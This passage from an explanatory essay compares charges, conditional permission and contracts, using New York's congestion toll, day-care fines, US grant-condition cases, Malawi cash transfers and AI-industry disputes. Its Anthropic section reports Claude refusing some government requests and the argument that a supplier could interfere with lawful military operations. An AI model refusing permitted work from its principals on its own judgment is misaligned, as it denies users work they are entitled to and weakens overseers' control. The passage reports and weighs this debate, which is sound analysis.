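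Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. O'Shaughnessy's records also show that speeds in the zone had been falling by about 5% a year since 2022. If that decline would have continued without the toll, flat speeds mean the toll raised speeds by about 5%, and the MTA's figure implies a gain of about 10%, close to Cook and colleagues' estimate. Drivers experience only the actual speed. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) found that entries had fallen below their first-year level, yet the city's indicator, which tracks yellow taxis, showed slower traffic.

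Later evidence has largely failed to support official claims about cleaner air. The MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* announced a 22% fall in pollution. In August 2026, the NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling*, which controls for many other factors, found that pollution in the zone had stayed the same or fallen slightly.

O'Shaughnessy estimates that drivers and passengers paid about $700 million in the first year, a quarter of it through surcharges on taxi and Uber rides. Many of the people who benefited paid nothing. Cook and colleagues found that traffic also sped up outside the zone, especially on roads that lead to it, and that untolled trips so far outnumber tolled ones that their small gains make up most of the benefit to drivers. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) found that ambulances also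 arrived sooner.

Support for New York's toll seems to have grown, but the evidence is weaker than in Stockholm. Kessler (2026) says in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap* that polling flipped almost immediately, while Streetsblog NYC describes approval as rising from very low to "middling". Both sources favour the toll. Voters re-elected Governor Kathy Hochul in November 2026 and, according to Colon (2026) in *Election Recap*, defeated opponents of the toll, though many other issues affect elections. Most travellers also never pay the toll, since about 90% of trips into the zone are not by car.

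We can't tell from either city what a full corrective charge would do. Hochul postponed a planned $15 toll and then cut it to $9, with a rise to $12 due in 2028. O'Shaughnessy calls the reduced toll a small fraction of the harm that driving does.

### When a price makes people less willing

In each of these cities, charging for something reduced it. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a case where charging for lateness increased it. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. and a teacher had to stay behind if they didn't. Six centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late, and dropped it twelve weeks later. The other four centres never had a fine.

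| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled after the day-care centres began fining parents for late pickups, and it stayed high after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and couldn't decide between them. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so they may have worried that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expelling the child, until they learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. Or they may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour, which decent people don't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy for less than a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

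Both explanations fit a simple model. Let v be what the extra time is worth to a parent, and m everything that discourages lateness apart from money, including guilt and fear of expulsion. Before the fine, the parent comes late if v > m. A fine of f changes the condition to v > f + m′, where m′ is whatever discouragement remains. Lateness therefore rises when the fine is smaller than the discouragement it removes (f < m − m′).

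In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres with data on each family. Lateness rose again, and rose further once the fine ended. The increase was larger among families who had already been late more often. Two studies by the same pair, with the same small fine, still don't show that fines usually backfire.

The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine got the opposite result in its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced a penalty. But the town had first consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff. The penalty also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town introduced these measures together,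 so nobody can tell which ones mattered, and the comparison covers only two years.

The size of the payment probably matters. In an experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini describe alongside their first day-care study, people who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people who were not offered this payment. Deschamps and Pénin cite work in which moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered to give, while larger payments increased it again. Other studies in their review found that Swiss citizens became less willing to accept a nuclear waste site nearby when offered compensation, and that sanctions damaged cooperation most where people had trusted each other. Rewards can also strengthen people's own motives if people see the rewards as recognition.

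Road tolls probably avoided this problem because few drivers had felt a duty to stay out of the city centre, so the toll had little goodwill to destroy. Likewise, none of the firms in the testing example tests unprompted. But suppose firms 1 to 30 had been testing because they thought responsible developers should, and a charge of $10,500 led them to see skipping the test as just another service they could buy. Firms 11 to 30 would stop testing. A charge of $80,500 would still get 80 firms to test, so the main danger is charging too little.

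### One price, unequal pressure

How much people will pay for something depends on how much they want it and how much money they have. A driver who enters Manhattan at peak times 20 days a month pays $180, or $2,160 a year. That is 5.4% of an income of $40,000 and 1.1% of an income of $200,000. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to income, as economists often assume, the toll is five times as great a burden for the poorer driver. That driver may cancel a hospital visit while the richer one pays to go to lunch, but this doesn't mean the lunch mattered more.

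The poor may still gain overall, because they also suffer from traffic. Nova SBE Public Policy Institute (2025), summarising the early version of Cook and colleagues' study, reports that speeds improved most in the poorest fifth of areas, where the typical household earns about $44,500. But this result is for whole areas, and a poor driver in one of them may be worse off.

Firms differ in the same way. A charge of $80,500 could finish off a start-up, while a very large company might barely notice it.

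An equal rebate reduces firms' losses without changing their incentive to test. The supplier could return its $1.61 million as a fixed $16,100 to each firm, whether or not it tests. Every firm would still save $80,500 by testing, so the same 80 would test, but firm 50 would lose $33,900 overall instead of $50,000. When people pay the charge, an equal rebate favours the poor as long as they pay less in charges than the average person. A low-paid plumber who has to drive a van full of tools into the zone every day could still lose. New York instead spends its toll revenue on public transport, which doesn't help the plumber much either.

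Linking the charge to income helps the plumber directly, but the charge then no longer matches the harm, because a poor driver's van takes up as much road as a rich driver's. MTA's *Low-Income Discount Plan*, New York's version, halves the peak toll for people who have incomes up to $50,000 or receive certain benefits, but, oddly, only after their first ten trips in a month. Someone who drives in 20 times pays $135 instead of $180, and someone who drives in ten times saves nothing. Applicants also have to send in tax or benefit documents. A charge that rose with a firm's revenue would tempt a large company to release its systems through a small subsidiary.

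A free allowance, such as a few untolled trips a month, protects occasional users without requiring proof of income. But the price is zero until the allowance runs out. If each of the 100 firms could make one untested release for free, none would test its first. Making allowances tradable solves this. Suppose the supplier gives each firm a fifth of a permit and requires a whole permit for every untested release. The 20 firms with the most expensive tests would buy the other firms' shares at about $80,500 per permit, and the other 80 would test. Each firm's original share would be worth about $16,100, the same as the rebate.

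Rebates and tradable allowances therefore compensate poor people for the pressure to change their behaviour, but do little to alter who changes it. Someone short of money is still the most likely to sell the allowance or stay at home to avoid the toll. Only a lower price for the poor alters that, and it does so by letting them do more of the harm the charge was supposed to reduce.

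## How does conditional permission work, and when does it leave no real choice?

A firm can pay a surcharge and carry on as before, but under conditional permission it has no such option. In the testing example, a firm that won't agree to test can't rent the supplier's machines at all.

### What a firm will put up with

Suppose access to the machines is worth V to a firm after it has paid its rent, the condition costs c to meet, and the firm's exit option is worth E. The firm accepts when V − c is greater than E, which is the same as:

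c < V − E

The right side of the formula is what the firm gives up by walking away, before counting the cost of the condition. It is roughly Emerson's dependence, measured in dollars. The supplier's control grows when its machines become more valuable or when the alternatives get worse. Both changes have the same effect in the formula, but a firm might see them differently if its supplier had just bought the only competitor.

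If access is worth $150,000 to every firm, the number that agree to test depends on the exit option:

| Value of the exit option | Most a firm will spend on testing | Firms that accept |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $150,000 | 100 |
| $69,500 | $80,500 | 80 |
| $144,500 | $5,500 | 5 |

With an exit option worth $69,500, the condition gets the same 80 firms to test as the charge of $80,500 did. The other 20, which paid the charge and remained customers, leave under the condition and release their systems untested from somewhere else, where the supplier has no influence over them. If the supplier makes $30,000 a year from each customer, it also loses $600,000 a year, and firms that know this may refuse the terms and wait for it to give in.

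If the firms have no other supplier, they all agree to test, and most are much better off testing than closing. Even firm 100 is better off by $50,000. The supplier could therefore add a second condition that has nothing to do with safety, such as a promise never to criticise the supplier in public, and all 100 firms would accept it as long as it cost them less than $50,000 each. The main danger of conditional permission is that someone who controls a thing others can't do without can use that control to get much more than they originally wanted it for.

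### Does the right to refuse include the right to attach terms?

A common defence of conditions is that a supplier that may turn everyone away may also do something milder and rent only to firms that test. On this view, a firm that dislikes the terms can decline them and be no worse off than if the supplier had never gone into business.

American judges have often reasoned this way about public money. In 1947 Oklahoma complained that the federal government would withhold funds unless the state removed an official who had taken part in politics. The Supreme Court admitted that the federal government had no power to regulate local political activity as such, but held that it could set the terms of its own grants. The Court reasoned that Oklahoma could protect its independence by refusing to remove the official, as it did.

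One weakness of the argument is that refusing everybody is expensive. A city that refused every building application would soon lose residents and taxes, so landowners have little to fear from its power to do so. Attaching terms to each permit costs the city almost nothing, and it can do so every day. The power to set terms, supposedly the smaller one, may therefore matter more to landowners than the power to refuse. It also lets a government trade permission for things it has no right to demand.

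The US doctrine of unconstitutional conditions addresses this last problem. Under it, a government sometimes cannot require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even if it was free not to provide that benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) explains that the Supreme Court has never set a universal test, but that judges repeatedly ask whether the condition is related to the purpose of the benefit and whether losing the benefit would hurt so much that the recipient has little choice.

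*Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) illustrates relatedness. The owners of a beachfront bungalow wanted to replace it with a larger house, and the state's coastal commission gave them a permit on condition that they let the public walk across their land. The state argued that the new house would block people's view of the ocean and so discourage them from visiting the beach. The Supreme Court found that a path across the property did not solve that problem. The condition looked more like a way to get a path without paying for it.

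Judges are more willing to uphold a condition when it governs how recipients spend the government's own money. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion, because the clinics could still do so in separate premises with other money. Courts also let defendants give up the right to a trial in exchange for a lighter sentence, even though the right is important and defendants are under serious pressure to give it up.

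These rulings are hard to reconcile. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, suspects that the Court calls a condition unconstitutional when it wants to strike it down, and a permissible choice about subsidies when it doesn't. Part of the pattern fits the theory that judges worry most when bargaining power is unequal, especially when the government is the only source of the benefit. That would explain why they protect individuals more than states. But the doctrine restrains only governments, so a private supplier with the same hold over its customers can ignore it, though other laws may limit what the supplier does.

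### Highway money and Medicaid

The U.S. Supreme Court considered how much pressure is too much in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress wanted a national drinking age of 21, but it wasn't clear that it could impose one, because the Constitution gives states broad control over alcohol. So in 1984 it told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold part of the highway money from any state where people under 21 could legally buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued.

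The Court upheld the condition by seven votes to two. It held that conditions on federal grants must serve the general welfare, be clear enough for states to know what they were agreeing to, and bear some relation to a federal interest. Congress also could not pay states to violate people's rights, for example by inflicting cruel punishments. The drinking-age condition easily met these requirements. Young people had been driving to neighbouring states with lower drinking ages and driving home drunk, and the highway programme was meant to make travel between states safe.

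Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought this connection was too loose. In a passage reproduced on the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole (1987)* page, she agreed that Congress could insist on safe highways in return for its money, but denied that it could use the money to change other areas of state life only slightly connected to highways. Her worry seems reasonable, because almost everything people do has some connection to roads.

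South Dakota also argued that the scheme must be coercive because it had worked so well. The Court's majority disagreed, and the formula above suggests why the majority was right. When nearly everyone accepts a condition, c must be smaller than V − E for nearly everyone, but that could be because the condition is easy to meet rather than because refusal is ruinous. South Dakota stood to lose only 5% of the money from certain highway programmes, which the Court called "relatively mild encouragement".

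Twenty-five years later, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*, 2012), the Court reached the opposite conclusion about a much larger sum. The federal government and the states jointly fund Medicaid, a health programme for people on low incomes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend Medicaid to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133% of the federal poverty level. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including the money for people the programme already covered.

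Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the controlling opinion. He compared the two cases by the share of a state's whole budget that it stood to lose:

| | *Dole* | *NFIB* |
|---|---|---|
| What the state had to do | Raise the drinking age to 21 | Extend Medicaid to a large new group |
| What it could lose by refusing | 5% of certain highway funds | All federal Medicaid funds |
| Share of the state's budget | Under 0.5% | Over 10% |
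| Roberts's view | The state could refuse in practice | "A gun to the head" |

The difference is more than twentyfold, and Roberts declined to say where between the two figures the line falls. Lower courts had long doubted that a line could exist. Several reasoned that a state can always refuse federal money and raise its own taxes instead. A state can legally do this, but its residents would then pay for their own health programme while their federal taxes kept paying for those of other states.

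Roberts also treated the expansion as a new programme, and objected to Congress using the old programme's funding to force states into the new one. The government pointed out that the original law had reserved the right to amend Medicaid, and that Congress had amended it more than 50 times. Roberts replied that those changes had adjusted a programme for particular needy groups, such as disabled people and families with children, whereas this one made Medicaid part of a plan for universal coverage. In his view, states could not have foreseen this change when they joined.

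The lower court had found no coercion in the same facts. It noted that states had nearly four years to decide, that the federal government would pay for most of the expansion, and that officials could withhold only part of the money. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, thought the expansion was plainly related to Medicaid. The argument about new and old programmes seems weak, since a lawyer can describe any large enough amendment as a new programme.

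Roberts considered the cost of the expansion, c, irrelevant and looked only at V − E, the loss from refusing. He compared the threat to "your money or your life", which is coercive whether the victim is carrying one dollar or $500. Ignoring c makes sense if the worry is about power, because someone who can impose a huge loss for refusing a small demand can later make a large one.

The Court let the expansion stand but stopped the government from taking existing Medicaid money away from states that refused it, so those states would miss out only on the new funds. Some states, including Texas and Florida, then refused, which suggests that the original threat would have made a real difference to their decisions.

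### Cash for going to school

Nobody could observe what the states would have done with the same money and no conditions, but Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2011), in *Cash or Condition?*, made that comparison for families in Zomba, a poor district of southern Malawi. They randomly assigned areas to three groups and followed 2,284 unmarried schoolgirls aged 13 to 22 in those areas. One group got no payments. In another, parents received $4 to $10 a month and girls $1 to $5, but only if the girl had attended at least 80% of school days in the previous month. The third group got similar payments with no condition. The programme ran through 2008 and 2009.

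| | No payments | Effect of conditional payments | Effect of unconditional payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms enrolled, out of six | 4.79 | +0.54 | +0.23 |
| Ever married | 18.0% | −1.2 points | −7.9 points |
| Ever pregnant | 24.7% | +2.9 points | −6.7 points |

The condition more than doubled the effect of the money on enrolment. Girls in the conditional group also did better in English than those in the unconditional group. But unconditional payments substantially reduced marriage and pregnancy. Conditional payments had no clear effect on either, since the differences shown for them in the table could easily be due to chance.

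The explanation lies mostly with the girls who left school. In the conditional group, their payments stopped but could resume if they returned. In the unconditional group, girls who left kept receiving payments. Among girls who were out of school in early 2010, 50.8% of the conditional group had married, compared with 46.9% of those who had never received payments and 25.2% of the unconditional group. Baird and colleagues warn that this isn't a randomised comparison, because the payments affected who stayed in school. Still, about 40% of girls had left school in both the unconditional group and the group without payments, so a difference in who left probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

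The condition therefore took money away from the girls most likely to marry young. It also made the programme look cheaper, because girls in the conditional group received an average of 14.1 of the 20 possible payments, compared with 17.9 in the unconditional group. Much of that saving came from not paying people who needed the money.

The smallest conditional package, $5 a month for parent and girl together, produced the whole effect on enrolment, and larger payments made no detectable further difference. Perhaps the remaining girls faced obstacles that a few more dollars couldn't remove. Without the condition, parents had to be paid more than $10 a month to produce the same gain in enrolment.

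Baird and colleagues also suggest, on thin evidence, that the condition improved attendance most when families were short of food and needed cash badly. That would fit the formula, since the same payment is worth more to a hungry family. However, the difference in attendance between the two paid groups in the hungry season of 2009 could have been due to chance, and the clearer difference came in early 2010, after the payments had ended.

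The trial also shows how much a condition depends on checking. When the researchers asked the girls, unconditional payments seemed to increase enrolment more than conditional ones, but teachers' reports showed the opposite. In one term, school registers showed that 17% of the girls who received no payments and claimed to be enrolled had not attended at all. Girls in the conditional group exaggerated less, perhaps because they knew someone was checking.

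Few of the gains lasted. *When the Money Runs Out* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2019) found that, more than two years after the payments stopped, the unconditional group's advantages in marriage, pregnancy and HIV infection had disappeared. Marriages and births had jumped as soon as the money ended. Conditional payments did have lasting effects on a separate group of girls who had already dropped out when the programme began. Many of them went back to school, and they later had fewer children, but they didn't earn more.

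By most of the tests philosophers use, the programme in Malawi didn't coerce anyone. The girls received no payments before it began, so refusing the condition left them where they started. A condition can still do harm by keeping help from people who can't meet it.

### Chips for China

The US government requires companies to get a licence before they export advanced AI chips to China. In August 2025 the chip makers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there, in return for licences. That December, President Donald Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, in return for a 25% share. Rules issued in January 2026 added conditions, including testing by an independent laboratory and a limit on volume. The terms have changed often, so the January version may no longer be in force.

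The companies had clear reasons to agree. A seller that makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales still keeps 35 cents after handing over 15. It can sell chips in other countries, but only the US government can let it legally sell from the United States to Chinese customers.

Those customers can also go elsewhere, by buying Chinese chips or renting computing capacity abroad, and their own government can tell them not to buy American chips. In 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged purchases of the H20, the Nvidia chip covered by the 15% deal. Nvidia's sales of it that autumn were insignificant, so the American licence was worth little without Chinese permission.

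The revenue share also fails the kind of test that the Court applied to the beach house. The government restricts these chips because it thinks they could strengthen China's military, and taking 15% of the revenue doesn't make them less useful to an army. Testing and volume limits are much more closely related to that concern. Two more specific legal objections are that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications.

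### Broadband money and state AI laws

The federal government has also tried to use broadband grants to discourage states from regulating AI. Congress created the $42.45 billion grant programme in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. In 2025 some senators proposed tying broadband money to a pause on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the pause. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws the part of their grants not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allowed.

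A state that wants to keep its AI law can give up this money or find it elsewhere. In an early sign of how states might respond, New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI systems, about a week after the order. But the legislature had passed the bill months earlier, and one state's decision doesn't show what the others will do.

New York's decision is less surprising given the amounts. Its whole broadband allocation was about $665 million over several years, while the state spends roughly $250 billion a year. Losing the entire grant at once would cost the state about 0.3% of a year's budget, which is close to the figure in *Dole* and far below the one in *NFIB*. The share would be larger in a rural state with a small budget.

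A state would probably do better to challenge the condition on other grounds. Broadband is less closely related to AI regulation than highways are to drunk driving. *Dole* also requires Congress to state its conditions clearly, and states joined the programme under terms that Congress wrote in 2021, which did not mention AI laws. It isn't obvious that a president can add a condition later.

### Access to powerful cyber tools

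AI developers can use conditional permission too. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a hospital repair its systems or a criminal break into them, so some developers offer access in tiers. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The permission is access to cyber abilities that ordinary customers don't get, and the condition is the developer's approval.

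A developer can ask applicants to prove who they are and show that they have authority to test the systems they plan to examine. For a hospital's security team, that may mean a few hours of paperwork. This condition differs from a safety test that costs some firms more than others, because a criminal can't meet it honestly, however much they spend. The developer can therefore screen people out without knowing how much each of them wants the tool.

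The exit options are a less restricted model from another developer or an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines. If these are nearly as good, V − E is small for everyone. Criminals will use them, and so will some defenders, to avoid the paperwork. This switching is hard to measure because the people a developer most wants to exclude don't report where they went. A long list of approved users would show that defenders found the terms acceptable, but not that attackers lacked a comparable model.

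If one developer's model is far ahead, defenders depend on it much more, especially if they expect attackers to get something similar soon. A hospital in that position would probably accept almost any terms. Identity checks fit the reason for restricting the tool, but the developer could also demand the hospital's data or an exclusive contract, and the hospital would have much the same reason to agree.

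## How do contracts bind, and what happens when one side refuses the terms?

A supplier that rents machines only to firms that test can drop or change that condition at any time. A contract commits both sides for a period, so the supplier can count on next year's tests and the firm on next year's rental. The contract is useful only if firms are willing to sign it and then keep to it.

### Signing, then performing

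A contract therefore works only if the firm prefers signing it to taking its exit option and, once it has signed, prefers performing to cheating.

Suppose, as before, that access to the machines is worth $150,000 a year to each firm and that its exit option is worth $69,500. A firm that means to keep its word signs if its test costs less than $80,500, which is the same result as under conditional permission. But a firm can also sign, take the machines and skip the test. Let c be the cost of the test, q the chance that the supplier catches a cheat, and F the penalty. Cheating saves c and costs qF on average, so the firm performs when:

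c < qF

If the supplier catches one cheat in four and the penalty is $200,000, cheating costs $50,000 on average. Firms 1 to 49 test, firms 51 to 100 cheat, and firm 50 could do either at the same cost. All 100 still sign, because even firm 100 can cheat and be $30,500 better off than it would be elsewhere, so a supplier that only counted signatures would miss the cheating.

A penalty of $324,000 raises the average cost of cheating to $81,000. The first 80 firms now sign and test. The supplier loses the other 20 as customers, but they would not have tested anyway.

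The supplier shouldn't set the penalty as high as $10 million, because audits sometimes penalise honest firms by mistake. If this happens to 2% of honest firms a year, the $324,000 penalty costs each honest firm $6,480 a year on average, and only 74 firms sign. A $10 million penalty would raise that average to $200,000, and nobody would sign. Many courts also refuse to enforce a penalty that is far out of proportion to the harm.

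The supplier could instead end the contract of any firm it catches cheating. This deters firm 10, which makes $70,500 a year more by staying and testing than by leaving. Firm 79 makes only $1,500 a year more that way, so it would rather cheat until it gets caught. The threat is weakest for the firms that find testing most expensive, which are also the most tempted to cheat.

### Hold-up

The supplier has made a promise too, and its temptation to break that promise grows after the firm signs.

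Before signing, a firm choosing between two equally good suppliers can reject one over an extra demand worth a dollar. After signing, it rewrites its software for the supplier's machines, moves its data and trains its engineers. If switching to an equally good supplier would then cost $200,000, the firm will accept any extra demand worth less than that. Economists call it hold-up when the supplier takes advantage of this. The economist Oliver Williamson called the change from many possible partners to one the "fundamental transformation".

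The supplier could raise the rent by $199,000, or it could ask for something else worth that much to the firm, such as its customer data or a promise not to work with a rival. If all 100 firms are equally stuck, the supplier can extract almost $20 million a year from them, at least until they decide moving is worth it. The firms created this power by settling in, so the supplier didn't have to improve its machines or buy a competitor to gain it.

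Firms can anticipate this, which causes a different loss. Suppose the supplier's special software tools would save a firm $120,000 but would also create the $200,000 cost of leaving. A firm that expects the supplier to exploit that cost won't use the tools, and loses the $120,000 saving. The supplier can promise not to exploit it, but the firm has little reason to believe a promise that would cost the supplier $200,000 to keep.

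A powerful supplier can therefore gain by limiting its own power over customers. It might fix the rent for five years, agree to pay a departing customer's moving costs, or use standard software so that leaving costs the customer $20,000 instead of $200,000.

None of this removes the problem completely, because a contract can only deal with events that somebody thought of. A five-year contract for AI services has to cover systems that nobody has built yet. The firm also faces the same $200,000 when the five years are up. Customers can hold up suppliers too. If a supplier builds a data centre for one large customer, that customer may want a discount as soon as the building is finished.

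### OpenAI and Cursor

Some contracts let one side leave if a particular event happens, and a supplier used such a clause in 2026. Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among AI models from several developers. On 14 August, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX, one of Elon Musk's companies, had already absorbed two of his other businesses, the AI developer xAI and the social network X, formerly Twitter.

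Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI proposed to cut Cursor off on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed, and to provide no new models before then.

OpenAI's reason was that it couldn't trust the new owner. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

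Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". But he put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5%, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers who wanted OpenAI's models could have kept using them in Cursor through their own accounts. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* also quotes an Anthropic co-founder promising more computing capacity for Claude models in Cursor. Cursor therefore had quite good alternatives to its contract with OpenAI. The same clause would have given OpenAI enormous power over Cursor if OpenAI's models had handled 80% of its traffic.

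OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline came instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained its most advanced one, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it had obtained stronger protections on how people could use its models and their output. Neither side disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

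It isn't clear who gave way. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may not have wanted to lose a popular outlet before listing on the stock market, and that SpaceX may have wanted OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. OpenAI may have used the threat to get the protections it wanted, or found that leaving would hurt it more than it had thought.

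OpenAI could reopen the bargain after Cursor had spent nearly four years building on its models. This was not quite hold-up, because both sides had agreed in advance that OpenAI could leave after a change of owner. A firm that agrees to such a clause should consider the possibility of losing the supplier when it judges what the deal is worth.

### Terms nobody reads

The programmers who used Cursor had no part in these negotiations. Like most people, they are usually offered contracts on standard terms, which they can accept or decline but can't change.

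Hardly anyone reads standard terms, and skipping them is often sensible. Suppose reading them takes an hour and has a 1% chance of revealing a clause that would cost the reader $200. Reading them then saves $2 on average, and only if the reader can find a similar service without that clause.

It is hard to explain in what sense people consent to the standard terms in a contract. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn suggested in 1960 that people agree specifically to the few terms they have discussed, such as the price, and give blanket assent to the rest, provided that none of it is unreasonable or indecent. That seems to describe roughly what people think they are doing. But it doesn't settle much, because someone still has to decide which terms are unreasonable, and judges only see the ones that somebody challenges in court.

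Careful readers may protect other customers if there are enough of them. A supplier that can't tell who reads the terms may leave out a nasty clause to avoid losing the customers who do. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to software sellers' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, which is probably too few to worry a seller. Large business customers are in a better position because they have lawyers who read the terms and bring in enough business to get them changed.

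Unread contract terms are much better for taking rights from people than for steering their behaviour. A term can't change what people do unless they hear about it somehow. If the supplier puts a promise to test on page 40, the manager of firm 3 may click "agree" and never find out that the firm should be testing. But a term can take away people's right to sue or control over their data without their noticing.

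### Anthropic and the Department of War

Both sides certainly read the terms in the dispute between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department).

The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, and in July it signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to a later court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those against the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

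The department rejected those too. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the department held that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, without a private vendor dictating how. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could not "in good conscience accede to" the demand.

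The department also threatened an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. This would have been a hard restriction, since Anthropic could no longer have declined. It isn't obvious that a law about prioritising orders lets the government rewrite a supplier's terms. The threat also seemed inconsistent with the department's other threat, to declare Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, since it would be strange to force a company to supply something too dangerous for the military to use. The department could answer that the danger came from the restrictions, which the order would have removed.

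The government went ahead with the other threat. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred the department's contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had traditionally kept for firms linked to foreign adversaries. It made the designation under two laws, and A&O Shearman's *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to challenge its designation under each law in a different court.

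| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2 to 1 |
| Effect | The court permanently blocked the designation | The designation stayed in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it in public. The evidence included public statements by Trump and Hegseth tying the designation to what Anthropic had said, and an internal memorandum that listed the company's dealings with the press as a reason for raising its risk level. Lin also found that the department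 had misunderstood how Claude works, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if given the chance.

The D.C. Circuit was applying a law with a broader idea of risk. As The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains, the majority asked whether a supplier could deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government thinks it needs. It did not require hostile intent, because it read the law as concerned with a supplier's conduct rather than its motives. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. It thought the department's failure to follow the usual procedure was harmless, because a hearing wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind.

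That last point is hard to accept. If officials can skip a hearing because they have already decided, the hearing protects nobody.

The government's best argument is that soldiers need to know their software will work in the middle of an operation, and a supplier with moral objections might interfere with it. The majority noted that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas mission, which alarmed both the department and the contractor that provided the software. Claude had also refused some of the government's requests. The government has a democratic argument too. Voters can remove the people who run the army but not the people who run Anthropic, so it is fair to ask why a company should decide which lawful operations go ahead.

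The facts only partly support the argument about reliability. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and Anthropic had resolved the refusals. The majority relied instead on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates, which is true of almost any software company. The Pentagon also kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so commanders can't have thought it very unreliable.

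Anthropic's best argument is that it was only declining to sell certain uses of its product, as suppliers often do, and that the government could have bought from someone else. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions, and argued that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He also thought that current AI systems were too unreliable to run weapons on their own, and a supplier is well placed to judge the quality of its product. If the D.C. ruling stands, any contractor that insists on limits could receive the same label. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects to the ruling on similar grounds in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

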